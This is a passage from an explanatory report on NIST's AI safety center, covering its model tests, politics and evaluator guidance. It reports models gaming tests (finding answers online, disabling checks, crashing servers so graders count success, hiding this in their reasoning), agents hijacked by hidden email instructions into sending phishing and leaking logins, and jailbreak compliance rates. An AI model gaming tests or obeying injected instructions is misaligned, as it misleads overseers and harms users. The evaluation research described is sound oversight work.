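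The main argument against NIST testing models itself was that testing for danger could damage its relationship with companies, which was what made it useful. Buyers can use face recognition scores to see which product works better. But a finding that a model can help make a biological weapon would suggest that nobody should sell the model, and another agency might act on that finding, as the Post Office did with AD-X2. Companies that had volunteered for the test might then share less with NIST, including in areas unrelated to AI.

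This argument is plausible, but in 2023 it was largely a prediction. The face recognition tests had embarrassed some developers without driving the rest away, though a bad result could not have kept those developers' products off the market.

#### The House Science Committee's letter

Some of NIST's usual supporters in Congress worried instead about research grants that it planned to make through the Center. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for the grants. The planned recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most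 good possible and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

The six also doubted that the science was ready. They wrote that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". According to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom, the six saw "significant disagreement" among experts over how to measure or even define AI safety. NIST issued a public request for information on December 19, asking for advice on standards for evaluating and red-teaming models. It's unclear whether the letter prompted the request.

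The lawmakers wanted NIST to do its AI work slowly and in the open, and Lofgren later signed a request for more money for the Center. Their complaint applies to setting methods as much as to testing. If experts cannot agree on how to measure a danger, NIST will have trouble writing a sound standard for it, and running some tests may be the quickest way to find out which measurements work.

#### Reports of unease among staff

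In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported anger inside NIST over Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Raimondo had reportedly chosen him for a senior post at the Center. Some employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, would compromise NIST's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden had asked for work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified".

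The evidence for a revolt is thin. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, quoting Ars Technica, noted that the story relied on two anonymous sources. Christiano became head of AI safety under Kelly in April. Still, the people with the most experience testing models for catastrophic risks often came from a small community with strong opinions about those risks, which is a problem for a measurement agency that has to appear to have no stake in the result.

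#### Money and buildings

NIST was also short of money and working in poor buildings. The National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (2023), written by a panel of outside experts, describes leaks and floods that destroyed an electron microscope and forced NIST to abandon a basement laboratory used for quantum computing research. It also describes problems with air conditioning and lighting that kept NIST from meeting normal demand for some reference materials, including one for infant formula. According to Techsooper's *Top tech companies seek more* (2024), a repost of Washington Post reporting, mold had driven some workers out of their offices, and some employees carried hard drives around campus because the internet connection was too weak to send large files.

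The Commerce Department answered that the AI staff would work in well-equipped offices. That reply is partly fair, since testing a model doesn't require a humidity-controlled laboratory, and developers or cloud companies can supply the computers.

Hiring was probably the bigger problem. Locascio told a House hearing in May 2024 that a smaller budget had forced NIST to freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programs (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2024). The senators had asked for $10 million to set up the Center, and *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) announced a bipartisan House request for the same amount. Congress provided up to $10 million in March 2024. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overhead, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people for a year and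 no computing. Any further money would have to come from NIST, which was already cutting back.

#### A private evaluator's advice

Apollo Research, a British start-up that tests models for deceptive behavior, answered NIST's request for information with a plan in which NIST would do little testing itself. Apollo wanted NIST to standardize basic terms such as "evaluation" and "red-teaming", set minimum requirements for reporting results, and lead work on requirements for evaluators. It wanted AI evaluators to be checked regularly, much as European accreditation bodies check the organizations that approve medical devices.

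Under this plan, people independent of the developer would do much of the testing. Apollo cited investigations into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which found problems with leaving important safety checks to the manufacturer. It also argued that developers should not know a tester's methods, because they might tune a model to pass without fixing the underlying danger. Testers would need more access than ordinary customers get. To tell whether a model lacks a skill or merely refuses to use it, they may need a version without safeguards, and sometimes permission to train it further.

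Apollo had an obvious interest in a market for independent testing, but it also proposed a way to check evaluators like itself. A government agency would collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and use them to see which evaluations had missed problems. Apollo thought NIST could be "a natural home" for this. That work might have made NIST look more like a regulator than running a few tests would have, because NIST would have been investigating failures in products already in use.

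### The first agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

On August 29, 2024, the Center announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) explained that each company would give the Center access to major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The Center would give the companies feedback on safety.

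Both companies already had some experience with outside testers. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, welcomed the agreement in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* and said the British institute had tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The U.S. and British governments had agreed in April to develop tests together.

The agreements are evidence against the fear that testing would scare companies away, since two of the leading developers gave NIST access they had no duty to provide. But this was an easy case, because both had promised the White House in 2023 to allow outside testing, and the Center had not yet published anything damaging.

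Even with access to the models, NIST needed help from other agencies to judge dangers to national security, because many of the experts on weapons and hacking work there. In November 2024, the Center set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring them together. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the NSA, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to test models jointly for risks in areas such as nuclear security, biology, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

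Through TRAINS, NIST could get expertise for less than it would cost to hire, and it gained a coordinating role that suited its experience running committees. But TRAINS also tied the Center to the military and intelligence agencies, including the NSA, the source of Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The Center and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. Both models are long out of date, so the tests are now mainly interesting for how the institutes ran them.

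The two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the results. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the procedure for Sonnet. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read its attempts for anything holding it back. They adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, then ran the full set of tasks. For tasks such as hacking, the model read the task, then repeatedly proposed a command and saw the result. A hacking task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

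The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the best score among older models the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test and tester | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking tasks (Center) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
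| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (British institute) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (Center) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (British institute) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (British institute) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are tiny. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking tasks, and the best other model solved 14. The British institute had only 14 tasks at apprentice level, which it defined as the skill of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity. Sonnet solved five of them and the runner-up solved four. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 61% for Sonnet's score on the apprentice tasks, which is too wide to be very informative about the model.

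The evidence that o1 was better at hacking is stronger. o1 solved every public task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of the others could. Because all the models attempted the same tasks, this is more convincing than the gap between two percentages.

Only the Center published results on biology, using multiple-choice questions from a public set called LAB-Bench. Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, scientific figures and DNA cloning, and about as well as them on questions about tables. It slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had sequence-analysis software. The Center acknowledged that the questions covered practical research, not weapons, and that studies with people in a laboratory would be better evidence of how much a model helps.

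The clearest findings concerned Sonnet's safeguards. When the Center made harmful requests without any tricks, 98% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. An AI model scored the answers, and the Center had checked its scoring against 50 answers graded by hand. The British institute reused an attack it had developed for the previous Sonnet without changing it. On one set of harmful questions, the new model complied 78% of the time, and it complied at least once in five tries on 98% of the questions. The institutes did not test safeguards for o1.

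#### What could have skewed the results

The institutes had little time for testing before release. They received an early version of o1 that did not yet have all its final safeguards and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff built workarounds, but in their second technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better adapted to tools might perform better. The British institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available. Both institutes had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a well-funded attacker might get more out of either model.

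Sonnet's score on the British apprentice tasks also rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, which used 13 tasks instead of 14. The second report's summary gives o1 a score of 46% on these tasks, but its detailed results give 36%. In the Sonnet report, the British institute disclosed that it had not run some software tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical faults as the model's failures. Such problems are common in new testing programs, but NIST's name gave these results more authority than they deserved at that stage.

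The Center used public sets of questions and tasks for all its published tests of the two models, so a private laboratory with the same early access could have run them. NIST's advantage was its early access and help from other agencies. For o1, hacking experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The British institute relied less on public material, as 32 of its 47 hacking tasks were private.

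In a third exercise that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to NIST, they chose well-known tests, even though some had become too easy for leading models, because they wanted to learn how to test together.

#### Who decided what the results meant

The two institutes wrote that nobody should treat the results as a sign that either model was "safe or appropriate for release". They evaluated the models and left the developers to decide what to do about the results. This fit NIST's mission well, because NIST had measured the models without approving or condemning them.

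But others drew conclusions about safety. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the Sonnet report's results on biology and safeguards raised alarming questions about AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI saw findings before they released their models, but the institutes did not publish them until four weeks after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results.

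### Four bills with different roles for NIST

The Center was created by executive decision, so a new administration could change or close it without asking Congress. In 2024, members of both parties backed bills that would have put some of its work into law. The bills differed mainly in how close they would have brought NIST to running tests itself.

| Bill | What NIST would do | Who would run tests |
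|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | House the Center permanently, do research and evaluations, support voluntary standards | The Center, with national laboratories and willing companies |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House) | House a renamed center for measurement research and voluntary best practices | The center, alongside outside partners |
| TEST AI Act (Senate) | Set up testbeds with the Energy Department, starting with a pilot | NIST and the Energy Department |
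| VET AI Act (Senate) | Write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems | Developers and outside verifiers |

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced with two colleagues in April 2024, came closest to what the Center was already doing. It would have made the Center permanent without giving it power over companies. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act was similar. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability within NIST, but it dropped the word "safety" from the name and put more weight on measurement research.

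Senators wanted the TEST AI Act to build on the testbeds that NIST's AI statute already let it set up. The Energy Department would have contributed computers and laboratories. The bill would have given NIST better places to run tests without making it the regular examiner of every new frontier model.

Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito took a different approach with the VET AI Act, which would have directed NIST to write guidelines for companies checking their own systems and for outside verifiers checking those systems for them. The guidelines would have covered subjects such as privacy, data quality and harm to people. An advisory committee would have recommended how verifiers could qualify for certification or accreditation, and NIST would have studied the market for their services. This was close to the arrangement for cryptographic modules, but without a federal certificate.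 It would have spared NIST the cost of testing each model, but companies could have ignored the guidelines or chosen a lenient verifier.

The bills could have worked together, with a permanent Center testing a few models for the gravest dangers and private verifiers handling more routine checks. Hickenlooper in fact sponsored both the VET AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Committees approved all four bills, but none became law. According to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz killed the Future of AI Innovation Act. Young planned to bring it back and was willing to rename the Center, but he waited to see what the new administration wanted. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reports that Obernolte also said he would reintroduce his bill.

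President Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for compulsory reporting, on his first day in office in January 2025. The Center remained, but still had no law establishing it. According to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, NIST employees were preparing in February for 497 job cuts across the agency, which sources told Axios would leave the Center "gutted".

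## Published tests of Chinese models and the question of neutrality, 2025 to 2026

The Center survived the change of administration, but its published tests shifted from American models to Chinese ones. The June 2025 reorganization had added comparisons with adversary systems to the Center's work on security risks. In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Lutnick gave the Center two different jobs when he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

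The White House added a more specific order in its AI Action Plan that July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes it in a letter to Lutnick. The Center was to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they followed the Party's talking points and censorship. This work had already begun elsewhere in the government. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English.

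The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while most leading American models are closed.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The Center published its first comparison under the new orders on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The tests came from 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and the Center had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main findings were:

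- **Capability.** The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Agent hijacking.** An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.
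- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini.
- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Party narratives that the Center considered inaccurate and misleading.
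- **Adoption.** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

In December the Center, then called CAISI, published scores on eight benchmarks for most of these models and a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
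| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
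| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model on all eight benchmarks, though by only about one point on MMLU-Pro. It beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group, on six. The size of the American lead therefore depended a good deal on which American model was compared with V3.1.

### Later assessments

The Center's next reports covered different ground.

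| Published | Model | Capability benchmarks | Security and safeguards | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 13 | Hijacking, jailbreaking | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | No | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 | Hijacking, jailbreaking, misuse | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2, both on hacking | Refusal of hacking tasks | No |

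Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model yet but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, especially in hacking and math. That description was grudging, since Kimi's score on CVE-Bench was almost 14 points higher than V3.1's. On the political test, Kimi's answers varied widely by language, agreeing with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with September's.

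#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement came from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that were not public. One was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote. A model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

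The Center used private tasks to guard against models having trained on the answers. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which kept it from dropping the ones where V4 did well.

The Center converted these scores into a lag in months using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). The Center estimates these numbers from all the results together, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The lag is roughly the time since the best American models were at V4's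 level.

This is a sensible method, but a single number leaves out large differences between subjects. The Center weighted hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and math equally. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three math tests, so a company that wanted a math tutor might notice no lag, though the tests were almost too easy for both models. On the hacking benchmark, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, but the Center estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

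#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI published its assessment of the model on July 17, according to NIST, after a reported halt to its publications in June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months before.

GLM-5.2's security results were much better than DeepSeek's. The Center tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model also seemed to resist attacks longer than other open-weight models when an automated system kept devising new ones, though the closed American models did better still. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attack code, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than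 American models did.

In late July the Center and the British institute published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes called the work preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited what they could run.

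### Neutrality between companies

People who doubt the Center's neutrality may suspect it of favoring certain companies, favoring American models over Chinese ones, or promoting the industry it measures. Better testing could remove some of these suspicions, but not all.

The Center chose all four American models in the DeepSeek evaluation from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with it in 2024. It included no models from Google, Meta or xAI. The only American models in the main results for GLM-5.2 are also from OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be a harmless reason, such as better access, but a government chart that presents two companies as the national frontier has some marketing value for them.

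The Center has also published results that embarrass those companies. In its work on cheating in evaluations, NIST reported three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and one case involving OpenAI's o3. It found none for the DeepSeek or Anthropic models it checked. GPT-5 had the highest Cybench score in the December table, so this finding cast some doubt on an American result.

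A more serious imbalance is that all the Center's assessments of particular models since September 2025 concern Chinese ones, according to NIST's list of the Center's publications up to early December 2026. American models appear in them for comparison. The Center has described in some detail how GLM-5.2 handles dangerous biology questions, but it has published no similar report on a new American model.

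The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to government tests more generally in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It wanted standard tests to come from the free market, and warned that leading developers could use compulsory government testing to hold back open-source competitors. This worry is reasonable for tests that companies must pass before release, but weaker for published comparisons, which don't stop anyone from downloading the model.

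### Neutrality between countries

#### Software and prices

Lambert and Brand (2025), who follow open-weight models closely, criticized the Center's DeepSeek evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*. They accepted the scores on three knowledge benchmarks, which were close to DeepSeek's own. But they found the score far too low on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that companies rely on heavily in their marketing. They blamed a weak "harness", the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Their download figures also differed greatly from the Center's, partly because they left out old models such as GPT-2 and filtered out suspicious spikes.

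CAISI has since acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and limits on computing. In its V4 report, it said that it controlled the software and computing budgets to make models comparable. That is a good response to the charge that it singled out DeepSeek, though the same software can suit one model better than another. In 2026, CAISI took more care over this by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup and running the math tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%.

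The choice of American model for comparison can also change the result on cost. In September 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable" American ones, based on one American model. For V4, the Center explained that it had ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunk of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than that model's, and was lower on five of seven benchmarks.

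UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a different basis for comparison and reported a much larger cost difference. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. UK AISI chose Opus 4.5 because it was about as good at hacking as V4, rather than for its price. Both comparisons may be correct, but they would give a buyer very different ideas of how much V4 saves.

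#### Safeguards

The security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 did not test all the models under the same conditions. The Center tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus with the filters their developers provide to the public. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because a company that installed one of those models on its own servers would get none, though a careful company could add some. Since those American models were closed and the Chinese ones open-weight, it's also hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the country and how much from the way the companies release their models. Testing gpt-oss the same way, or putting the same free filter on every open-weight model, would help to separate the two.

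CAISI's choice is still defensible. Some companies will add no safeguards, and criminals can modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. CAISI notes that it tested misuse only through prompts, so its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In this respect, the tests may have made the Chinese models look safer than they are.

In the capability tests, the Center switched off the American developers' outer filters to see the most their models could do. This is the right way to estimate a threat, but it does not show what an ordinary customer gets, because the public version may refuse the same hacking task.

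#### The political test

A test that counts Chinese Communist Party narratives cannot detect an American or Russian slant. It can support the claim that DeepSeek repeats more Party propaganda than GPT-5, but not the claim that GPT-5 is politically neutral. Someone also has to decide which statements are inaccurate and misleading, and the Center was doing this on orders from a White House with strong views about China.

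Some evidence from outside the United States supports the finding. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found in its own tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs and a second model, derived from it, that acknowledged the camps. How much of the slant remains probably depends on how the developer changes the model, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to the product people use.

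After the Center dropped the test, Khanna complained in his August 2026 letter that it had stopped publishing on propaganda, contrary to the Action Plan, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for it. The plan's words "as appropriate" gave the Center some room to stop, but it is not clear who decided to stop or why.

#### Checking the results

Open-weight models are well suited to public testing because anyone can download the same files. The Center ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and published the main settings and computing limits. It used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and most of the capability benchmarks were public. The results apply to that setup, and the Center warned that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently.

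The American half of the comparison is harder to check. An outsider would need versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters. The Center also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had gone to only about 50 organizations by the spring. PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions are private. Scores can vary even on a public benchmark. In July 2026 GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code, in the Center's own report and 24% in the joint report with Britain, which did not explain the change.

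The best independent check so far comes from UK AISI. On 70 hacking tasks, it also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI is a close partner of the Center, so it is not a skeptical rival, but it wrote its own tasks and has no orders to promote American companies.

The Decoder described the Center's V4 results as showing that the American lead "keeps widening", but the British institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten in 2025. Both could be true, because a gap can grow in points while shrinking in months if the leading models start improving faster.

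The next model from Z.ai, GLM-5.3, made the question more urgent. In August 2026 the company delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test published by Japan's AI Safety Institute in October found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

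The strongest argument for publishing these tests is that the developers left so much out. Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. DeepSeek had reported many results for V4, but on benchmarks it chose itself. A private laboratory could have filled some of these gaps, but somebody would have had to pay it, and the developers and their American competitors all had an interest in the results. The Center's comparison had flaws, but no vendor paid for it, and it gave critics such as Lambert and Brand something specific to correct.

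### Measuring an industry and promoting it

NIST has always helped American industry, so some mixture of measurement and promotion is normal, but in September 2025 the two were too closely mixed. MeriTalk reported that the administration had ordered the comparison. In the second paragraph of the NIST announcement, before the detailed results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

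His claim about DeepSeek was partly justified. DeepSeek was far behind in hacking and in resisting attacks, but not on general knowledge, and V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight model on most of the December benchmarks. DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, that same week (Tom's Hardware, 2025), though the Center could hardly have tested it in time.

The claim about foreign AI went well beyond the data, because the Center had tested only one company from one country and could not show that a French or Japanese model was dangerous. In a post about the report, Lutnick also warned against letting adversaries "control AI". But a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, out of the developer's reach, although the model could still have a political slant or a hidden backdoor. The researchers were more careful, calling their findings preliminary and writing that growing use of these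 models "may pose a risk", according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

In the AD-X2 affair, a commerce secretary attacked the agency's results because they hurt a business, whereas Lutnick praised the Center's results because they helped American businesses. His praise was much more comfortable for the staff, but it also gave outsiders a reason to distrust the work. The Center's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 and Kimi K3 included no statement from him, which was an easy improvement that took nothing away from their scientific value.

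This conflict would remain even if the Center left the tests to others. The Center also has orders to work for American dominance of AI standards, so a Chinese or European developer could be just as suspicious of its test methods as of its published scores.

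## NIST's guidance for evaluators and what it can fix, 2025 to 2026

Lambert and Brand objected mainly to the DeepSeek evaluation's method, because they thought a weak harness had lowered the model's score. Clearer rules might settle some disputes like this one. Between November 2025 and November 2026, NIST published four main pieces of voluntary guidance for AI model evaluators.

| Publication | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
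|---|---|---|
| Posts on the Center's research blog | Models that cheat in tests | Published November 2025, with "preliminary" advice |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026, apparently not yet final |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark scores | Published February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft of November 2026, open for comment until February 22, 2027 |

### Models that cheat

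In 2025 the Center built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built the task, so a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule.

NIST distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination" the model obtains the answer, and in "grader gaming" it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Each percentage below is the share of test logs in which cheating led to a successful result. These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed cases.

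| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the Center's version (hacking) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

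NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a CVE-Bench task in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw to send a server into an endless loop. The model instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. Several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4, found the same loopholes. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. In one check, every model tried to guess the hidden string in at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly.

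The Center caused some of the faults itself. It accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, where agents found it. On CVE-Bench, it told models not to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers routinely read a program's source code. It also didn't tell the models that crashing the server without using that flaw would not count.

The Center had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran it without, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It now runs coding tests offline, limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved sites, and has rewritten its instructions to models. It advises other evaluators to review their transcripts with several AI reviewers, check the findings by hand,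 and publish the rules for each benchmark so that everyone runs it the same way.

These fixes take little effort and make scores more comparable, but they won't end the problem, because better models find new loopholes. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that the British institute had checked five OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating in hacking tests, and all five had tried to cheat. When asked, the models did not reliably disclose the cheating, and their written reasoning often left it out, so evaluators have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

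### The draft on automated benchmarks

NIST released AI 800-2 for comment on January 30, 2026. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency names its main readers as technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators. The draft covers benchmarks that a program or another AI model can score, and divides the work into three stages:

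1. **Decide what to measure.** Evaluators write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They then choose benchmarks and record whether each one measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it.
2. **Run the test.** They design a procedure that allows fair comparisons, resembles real use and keeps costs under control. They record settings such as the number of attempts, and look for bugs.
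3. **Report the result.** They give the uncertainty of each score, share details of the test, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

Smith (2026) adds in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, verifiable tasks that are stable over time, and worse for tasks that are subjective or involve people. NIST treats whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice, as the Center had learned from its own tests.

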